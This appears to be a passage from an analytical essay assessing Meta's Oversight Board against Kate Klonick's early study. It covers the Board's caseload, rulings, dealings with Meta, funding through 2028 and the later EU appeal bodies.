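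In the United States, the First Amendment would block many laws about online speech, so the Board displaces less regulation there than the critics suggest. This defence of the Board is weaker in Europe, and it does not apply to advertising, privacy or competition, where governments are freer to regulate. Klonick herself thought a show of good faith might help Facebook in "the looming legal battles".

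She also raised the possibility that Facebook would use the Board as a scapegoat. Gowder responds that a scapegoat can be useful. If the company's rules require it to remove a powerful politician's post, executives may find it easier to comply when the Board takes the blame. He accepts that the Board could also shield executives from criticism they deserve. Facebook can fairly blame the Board for a ruling on one post, but not for the rules, which the company still writes.

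The critics Klonick calls pessimists also foresaw perverse effects. Facebook might remove posts more carelessly, knowing it could send frustrated users to the Board. Or Facebook might leave more posts up if the Board proved harsh, since users could appeal only removals.

Jameel Jaffer, who directs the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, declined to be considered for membership. He told Klonick he feared Facebook would use seats on the Board to co-opt advocates and academics who would otherwise criticise it. Julie Owono, who runs the digital-rights group Internet Sans Frontières, joined because she thought Facebook was doing a "terrible job" on hate speech in places that were already tense. Both thought the company needed pressure, but they disagreed about whether a Board member could still apply it.

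### 170,000 posts a day

Critics whom Klonick calls realists doubted that the Board could handle the volume of appeals. Users appealed 40.9 million removals in the second and third quarters of 2019. Facebook reversed 10.1 million of them, which left 30.8 million posts down, or about 170,000 a day that users could have taken to the Board.

The true figure is probably lower, because Klonick's totals include spam, which the Bylaws exclude from the Board's jurisdiction. But Facebook's own estimate was similar, at as many as 200,000 a day, and the problem remains even if both figures are several times too high. If users took only one percent of these cases further, as Klonick supposes, there would still be 1,700 a day, or some 620,000 a year. If the Board decided a hundred cases a year, each of those users would have about a 1 in 6,200 chance of getting a ruling.

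Douek had predicted this in *Facebook's 'Oversight Board'* (2019), where she wrote that the Board would not hear enough cases to answer the demand for due process in individual decisions. She thought it could instead serve as a check on the rules and their enforcement in general. Gowder explains that to hear many more cases, the Board would have to give more of the work to its staff, who might gain too much influence, or to more panels, which might contradict one another.

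Klonick's more hopeful answer is that one case can represent many similar ones. A group that objects to a rule could organise a large number of appeals over the same kind of post, improving the odds that the Board takes one, and then argue that the rule itself is wrong. Facebook may still refuse to change the rule.

The numbers also show a weakness in her test. In a footnote, Klonick quotes the US Supreme Court's view that the core rights of due process are notice and a hearing. Her assessment deals at length with notice and with the independence of whoever holds the hearing, but almost nobody who appeals would get one. Her conclusion that the Board provides only "a modicum of procedural due process" seems about right.

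### Whether to call it a court

Klonick compares the Board to a court that protects individual rights under a constitution, an analogy she calls "valuable, but also imperfect". Like the US Supreme Court, the Board chooses its cases and has the final word on them, and it gathers facts like a trial court. But Facebook is the defendant in every case, and the Board is essentially a private arbitration system that Facebook built. Klonick doubts that the label matters much. She cites the philosopher of law Scott Shapiro, who says the United States Golf Association resembles a legal system in some ways and not in others.

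Other scholars thought the label mattered a great deal. *Metaphors matter*, a 2021 Hertie School blog post, criticises Klonick's article and Douek's work by name. It grants that both scholars say the Board is not a real court, but argues that their pages of comparison outweigh this disclaimer and make the Board sound like a legitimate public authority, which suits Facebook. It recommends calling the Board corporate self-regulation, because researchers have long studied why companies set up such bodies and when they work.

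In *Juridical Discourse for Platforms*, Kadri (2022) puts more of the blame on the companies, arguing that they promote courtroom language for their own gain. In *Constitutional metaphors*, Cowls, Darius and colleagues (2024) trace how the "supreme court" comparison spread and link such language to how platform governance comes to be seen as legitimate.

The criticism has some force. Comparing the Board to a court led Klonick to ask how well the documents protected its members from Facebook. Someone who started from self-regulation would more likely have asked what would happen to Facebook if it ignored the Board, and whether the threat of legislation backed the arrangement. Klonick discusses both questions, but her three-part test doesn't measure either. The comparison was still useful because it showed where the Board fell short of a court, above all in its lack of control over its own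 jurisdiction.

Before the Board existed, Klonick wrote an essay comparing Facebook's moderation to the common law, the body of rules that judges build up case by case. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Authoritarian Constitutionalism in Facebookland* replied that an authoritarian state was an equally good comparison, because the same people made the rules and judged the disputes. The Board separates those two jobs for the few cases it hears, but Facebook still makes the rules and users still have no vote.

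Douek herself later turned against the comparison of content moderation to a court. She said on Tech Policy Press' *The Sunday Show* that lawyers had dominated the debate, and that when they see a dispute about speech they think of the First Amendment and the "offline justice system". In her 2022 article *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking*, she argued that reformers paid too much attention to individual posts and too little to the design choices and automated removals that affect far more speech.

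In *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men*, Klonick (2023) replied that scholars had never held the simple view Douek attributed to them. She argued that individual decisions are part of any moderation system, and that treating them as a distraction could undo "hard-won improvements in transparency and procedural protections". She was defending procedure in general rather than the Board. The volume of appeals supports Douek's view that case-by-case review cannot be the main remedy, but a single appeal can reveal a fault that affects many posts.

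### What Klonick thought might follow

The five outcomes Klonick thought possible for the rest of the industry included the Board failing or mattering only to Facebook. Other platforms might also consult their own users and design their own bodies. She thought this would be the most legitimate course but the least likely, because it was slow and expensive. Or they might pay into the Trust and send their appeals to Facebook's Board. She considered this the worst outcome for speech, since one board would have to apply several sets of rules and might gradually make them alike.

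In the two outcomes she thought best for speech, each platform would have its own board, either set up through Facebook's Trust or modelled on its documents. She preferred the second, which would leave platforms freer to adapt the design. Large companies could then offer their systems to smaller ones, creating what she called a "market of rule sets".

Klonick thought governments might ignore the Board, treat its reasoning as persuasive in their own courts, or force it to work for them. The last possibility worried her most. The European Court of Justice had already made Google decide people's requests to remove search results about themselves. A court might likewise order the Board to rule on certain claims under one country's law and then require Facebook to apply the results worldwide.

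Klonick's last warning was about Facebook's greater reliance on software during the pandemic. Early in 2020 the company suspended most of its human moderation, because moderators have to work on special screens under supervision to protect users' privacy. Klonick feared that users would get used to this reliance on software. If Facebook later ended human review for good, she wrote, the Board would become "a vital procedural element" in protecting free expression. By her figures, though, the Board could review only a tiny fraction of the software's mistakes.

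## What the Board's record has shown since (May 2020 to December 2026)

Facebook announced the first Board members in May 2020, while Klonick's study was in press. According to her 2021 article, then-President Donald Trump complained to Zuckerberg about one of them, Pamela Karlan, a Stanford law professor who had testified in favour of his impeachment. Facebook kept her. Klonick had worried about the company's role in choosing members, but Zuckerberg no longer had the power to remove one.

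### The Trump ruling

Facebook suspended Trump's accounts in January 2021, after his supporters stormed the US Capitol, and asked the Board to review the decision. The Board received 9,666 public comments. On 5 May it upheld the suspension, but it criticised Facebook for making the penalty indefinite and gave the company six months to set a proper penalty. Facebook chose a two-year suspension. The company, by then called Meta, let Trump return in early 2023.

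Douek (2024), in *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy*, calls the ruling an abdication of duty, because the Board existed to make this kind of decision. Some commentators had compared the ruling to *Marbury v. Madison*, the 1803 case in which the US Supreme Court established its power to strike down laws. Douek accepts the comparison for the less flattering reason that the justices in *Marbury* also avoided a political attack by finding that they could not act on the dispute.

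The Board had some reason to send the case back to Facebook. The company had imposed a penalty with no end date and no clear standard for lifting it, and appeal courts often send a case back when they find such a fault. The Board also recommended that Facebook investigate its own role in spreading the election-fraud story behind the riot. Klonick had expected public attention to discourage Facebook from defying the Board. This case drew more attention than any other, yet Facebook obeyed only the binding part of the ruling and largely ignored the recommendation to investigate itself, which was the most awkward one for the company.

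### What the Board could hear

Users gained the right to appeal decisions to leave content up on 13 April 2021, about six months after the Board began work. Helfer and Land (2023) note in *The Meta Oversight Board's Human Rights Future* that the company authorised the change. An October 2022 amendment to the Bylaws also let the Board order a warning screen, where previously it could choose only removal or restoration.

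Even with the new appeals, the Board rarely made moderation stricter. Douek found that, up to the middle of 2023, it had a post taken down in only three of the cases where it changed the outcome, and had a post put back in all the others.

The Board's jurisdiction took much longer to reach accounts. In spring 2024, Douek wrote that the Board still had no power over decisions about accounts, advertising, groups or how Meta amplifies posts. By June 2026 the Board was examining an account ban, and Bell (2026), in *Even Meta's Oversight Board thinks its rules for banning accounts are baffling*, reported that the Board had "due process concerns" about how Meta handles bans. Meta must have agreed to this extension too, since the Board cannot widen its own jurisdiction.

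The Board was bolder in interpreting the powers it already had. One of its first cases concerned an Instagram post about breast cancer symptoms that Facebook had removed. Facebook restored the post and argued that there was nothing left to decide, but the Board heard the case anyway, reasoning that Facebook could otherwise end any review by correcting the mistake. In a case about protests in Russia, the Board overturned a removal because the company's own rule fell short of international human-rights law, although the Charter required it only to pay attention to human-rights norms. That decision cites an article by Klonick, the only academic article Douek found cited in any of the Board's rulings.

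### What Meta did not tell it

The Board depends on Meta for its evidence. It sends the company questions about each case, and Meta may decline to answer if it decides the Board does not reasonably need the information. By the Board's count, Meta fully answered 86 percent of the questions in 2022.

The worst known failure concerned cross-check, a programme that gives prominent users' posts an extra review before the company acts against them. It began as quality control and grew to cover millions of accounts. Facebook gave the Board a misleading description of the programme, which became clear after the *Wall Street Journal* published details from internal documents in September 2021. Later that month the company asked the Board for advice on cross-check. In October the Board publicly rebuked the company and arranged to meet Frances Haugen, the former employee who had leaked the documents.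 In December 2022 the Board recommended an overhaul, and Meta made some of the changes.

Klonick's theory of public pressure holds up fairly well here, except that the Board had no means of discovering the deception itself. It became useful after a leak exposed the company, because it could turn the scandal into specific demands and keep asking about them.

Meta could also take a subject away from the Board. In May 2022, against the Board's wishes, it withdrew a request for advice on moderating posts about Russia's war in Ukraine. It had earlier declined to publish a report on how it enforced its rules during the pandemic. Douek observes that these refusals and the one in the Trump case concerned three of the most consequential moderation subjects of the period.

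### Counting decisions and recommendations

In its first three years the Board issued 45 decisions. It received an average of 3,537 appeals a day in 2022, about twice the 1,700 implied by Klonick's supposition that one percent of eligible users would appeal to the Board. At 15 decisions a year, it issued about one decision for every 86,000 appeals. Most decisions missed the deadlines in the Bylaws. The obvious remedy was to appoint more members, but in April 2023 the Board announced that the best number was 26, not the 40 originally planned, and did not explain how it chose that number.

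The Board's overturn rate makes its relationship with Meta sound more hostile than it was. The Board reported that it had overturned the company in 70 percent of its first year's cases, but it counts a ruling as overturning Meta even when Meta already agrees that its original decision was wrong. Meta reviews each post again once the Board shortlists it, and in 2022 it concluded that it had been wrong in 32 of 50 cases.

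Figures for recommendations vary with the date and the counter:

| Who gives the figure | Recommendations | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The Board, to the end of 2023, as cited by Douek | 251 | Meta declined 50 |
| The Board's home page, September 2026 | More than 250 | 60 percent implemented or in progress |
| MediaPost, for 2020 to 2025 | More than 300 | About 75 percent implemented |

MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028* gives a higher implementation rate than the Oversight Board's home page, even though it uses a category that sounds stricter. The two are hard to reconcile, though the home page figures may be old. Any such rate also depends on what counts as carrying out a recommendation. When the Board asked Meta to spend more on digital literacy, Meta promised to continue its existing programmes and classed the recommendation as implemented in full.

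Nobody has published a figure for how often Meta has applied the Board's decisions to matching posts. Douek found that neither the company nor the Board had reported one.

### Douek's case against the Board

Douek credits the Board with real independence, and with reforms that campaigners had sought for years without success. The Board prompted Meta to commission an outside review of its moderation in Israel and Palestine, which found that unintended bias had harmed Palestinian and Arabic-speaking users. Meta also agreed to tell users when it removed a post at a government's request. Douek is less impressed that the Board got Meta to translate its Community Standards into Punjabi and discovered that Meta had mislaid an internal policy for three years. She doubts that catching mistakes like these should have required $280 million.

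Her main complaint is that the Board gives too little reasoning. It tests Meta's decisions against human-rights law, which was written for governments, and seldom explains how that law should apply to a company. For example, it allowed Facebook to ban blackface, including portrayals of the Dutch character Zwarte Piet, and accepted that a state could not impose a general ban, but it did not say why the rule should differ for a private company.

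The Board has also been careless with precedent. In June 2022 it approved a warning screen over a graphic video from Sudan because viewers could still choose to watch. Five months later it rejected a screen over a photograph of a dead body in Ukraine because the screen inhibited free expression. The two images may well have differed enough to justify both results, but the Board listed the first decision among its sources for the second without discussing it, so moderators cannot tell from the two decisions how to treat a similar image.

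Douek also objects to how the Board measures success. The Board tracks whether Meta adopts a recommendation, but rarely whether the change helps anyone. In 2023 it reported that its advice had caused Meta to send more posts to human reviewers. That is an improvement only if the reviewers make better decisions than the software, or if people benefit in some other way from human review.

She also thinks the Board habitually avoids hard questions. In July 2022 Meta asked whether it should go on removing false claims about Covid-19. Nine months later, the Board told it to keep the policy for now and to consult more people in reassessing each of the 80 claims it was removing. In a case about bare chests involving transgender and non-binary users, the Board told Meta to study the human-rights effects of its nudity policy and then define better criteria. The defence available in the Trump case is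 much weaker here, at least for Covid-19, because Meta had asked the Board for an answer.

Douek attributes all this to the Board's position between Meta and the public. The Board must be tough enough that the public doesn't dismiss it, but not so tough that Meta might ignore it and expose its weakness. Criticising Meta's procedures is safest, because it makes the Board look stern without giving Meta an unwelcome decision to defy. She concludes that people have been too quick to treat the Board's growing respectability as proof that it works.

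This is a serious problem for Klonick's hopes, which also depended on public trust. If Douek is right, the Board can earn enough respect to satisfy Meta without settling the questions that made people distrust the company.

### The human-rights defence

Helfer and Land view the same design more favourably. They think critics are wrong to compare the Board to a national court, which works within a settled legal system and can rely on others to enforce its judgments. They compare it instead to international human-rights tribunals, which receive far more complaints than they can hear and depend on the continued consent of the governments they judge. Such tribunals have often gained influence slowly, by deciding narrow cases and attaching broader advice. On this view, the Board benefits from having rulings that bind Meta only on single posts and policy recommendations that are optional, because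 Meta has less reason to resist while the Board builds its authority.

The comparison with human-rights tribunals makes the Board's early caution easier to understand, and it fits the way the Board used small cases to ask for large changes. It is less reassuring about the Board's survival, because a human-rights tribunal usually answers to many governments and can outlast the hostility of one, while the Board judges a single company that also funds it. Helfer and Land acknowledge that the Board's existence probably depends on further money from Meta. The Board also compares poorly on output. By their figures, it decided twenty cases in 2021, while the European Court of Human Rights, the only comparable tribunal with a budget near the Board's, reviewed 36,000.

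In its review of its first five years, the Board describes a progression from "bold experiment to essential institution". Meta's conduct in those years makes it hard to accept that the Board became essential.

### Meta changes course

In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and replace it with Community Notes, a system in which users write and rate corrections to one another's posts. It also loosened its rules on hate speech, notably on immigration and gender. The announcement changed what users could post more than years of the Board's individual rulings had. In April the Board complained that Meta had acted hastily and outside its usual procedure. But Meta had not broken a promise, because the founding documents left the Community Standards to the company alone.

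Meta later planned to test Community Notes in 16 Latin American countries. In September 2026, FinanzNachrichten.de reported in *Meta: Aufsichtsgremium warnt vor der Abschaffung unabhängiger Faktenchecks* that the Board thought the system had advantages for free expression but warned against abolishing independent fact-checks.

The Board was, if anything, more openly critical in 2026 than before. In June it said that a ban raised "serious questions" about how Meta disables accounts, according to MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process* (2026). In September it ruled on an AI deepfake video that falsely attributed views on immigration to a local politician in the UK. In *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views*, the Board ordered Meta, which had left the video up, to remove it as hate speech against refugees. It also called for stronger rules against AI-made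 images that harass people who are not public figures.

On 20 October the Oversight Board (2026) issued a statement about two election disputes. Shortly before the US midterms, Meta had removed an Instagram account belonging to No Kings, an American protest movement opposed to Trump. In Brazil, Meta had wrongly applied its fraud rules to the advertising accounts of President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, who was running for re-election. The Board's co-chairs asked why Meta had not protected the No Kings accounts through cross-check, the programme that had embarrassed the company five years earlier.

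*Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement* (Combs, 2026) reports that Meta blamed technical glitches for the removals, while critics suspected suppression. The Board described the removals as enforcement errors and did not accuse Meta of intending them. Its co-chairs also wanted to know why Meta's safeguards had not caught the errors sooner, which a glitch alone does not explain. They added that Meta had still not published measures of how well its election work performs, which the Board had requested after Brazil's 2022 election. The co-chairs' comments were a statement, not a ruling, so Meta had no duty to act on them.

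### The money

Meta has added to the Trust several times, though no document obliged it to:

| Date | Commitment |
|---|---|
| 2019 | $130 million, for two three-year terms |
| July 2022 | A further $150 million |
| 2024 | At least $30 million a year for three years |
| May 2026 | A further $13 million, to secure operations through 2028 |

The last two figures come from a Reuters report of 28 May 2026. The Board's future had looked worse eight weeks earlier, when Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported that Meta had told members it might stop funding the Board after 2028. Its sources said Meta had cut the Board's funding significantly that year and planned further cuts in 2027 and 2028. They also said that staff expected another round of layoffs and that Meta was referring fewer cases. Tech Brew's *Meta may cut the cord on its “supreme court”* (2026)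 reported that Meta had also dismantled much of its moderation that year and handed more of the work to AI and users.

heise online's *Meta's Oversight Board receives another 13 million US dollars* called the May payment a surprise. It is also small, at less than half of one year's funding under the 2024 pledge. That pledge is difficult to square with the reported cuts, unless the Board had been receiving well over $30 million a year or Meta went below its own minimum.

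Klonick was right that Facebook could not take back the money it had put into the Trust. Gowder's warning about the later years of a grant now looks just as sound, because Meta can put pressure on the Board merely by discussing the next payment. The Board's rulings and statements since May show no obvious sign that this has softened its treatment of Meta. Finding out whether it has would require looking at the cases the Board declined, and it makes those decisions in private.

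### Which of Klonick's futures arrived

Klonick imagined five outcomes for the industry, and the closest to what happened is a Board that matters only to Facebook's owner. Board members said early on that they hoped other platforms would join. In *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding*, his note on the 2026 funding, Board co-chair Carozza conceded that other companies "have not yet embraced" such scrutiny. Some, including Spotify and Twitch, have advisory councils, but these do not publish binding rulings on users' appeals. The outcome Klonick feared most for speech, in which many platforms send their appeals to one board, has not happened.

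The idea of outside appeals did spread, mainly through legislation. The EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, lets users take disputes with platforms to independent bodies that national regulators certify. One of them, Appeals Centre Europe in Dublin, started with a one-time grant from the Trust and hears disputes about several companies' platforms. This resembles Klonick's idea of using the Trust to build institutions beyond Facebook, except that the law requires platforms to deal with the centre. The certified bodies' decisions are not binding, unlike the Board's, but users are much more likely to get one.

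Chu, in *The Role of Quasi-Judicial Oversight in Global Tech Platform Governance*, argues that these bodies have the stronger claim to legitimacy, chiefly because someone other than the platform certifies them. She thinks they should still follow the Board in publishing their reasoning and making recommendations on wider problems, since settling disputes one at a time may leave a bad rule in place.

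Governments have mostly treated the Board as Klonick's milder predictions suggested they would. Israel's Supreme Court mentioned it in a 2021 judgment as an example of the due process Meta offers users. India created government-appointed committees to hear appeals against platforms, which resemble the Board but answer to the state. Klonick described a somewhat different danger, that a court would make the Board itself enforce one country's law worldwide.

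The Board has begun to look for work outside social media. Carozza wrote that the Board would share what it had learned with developers of AI models, and it has published an assessment of whether large language models stifle political speech. Neither step gives it any authority over an AI company. According to Platformer, one option in the talks with Meta was to break with the company, and the Trust would then set up a new entity to do similar work for other technology platforms.
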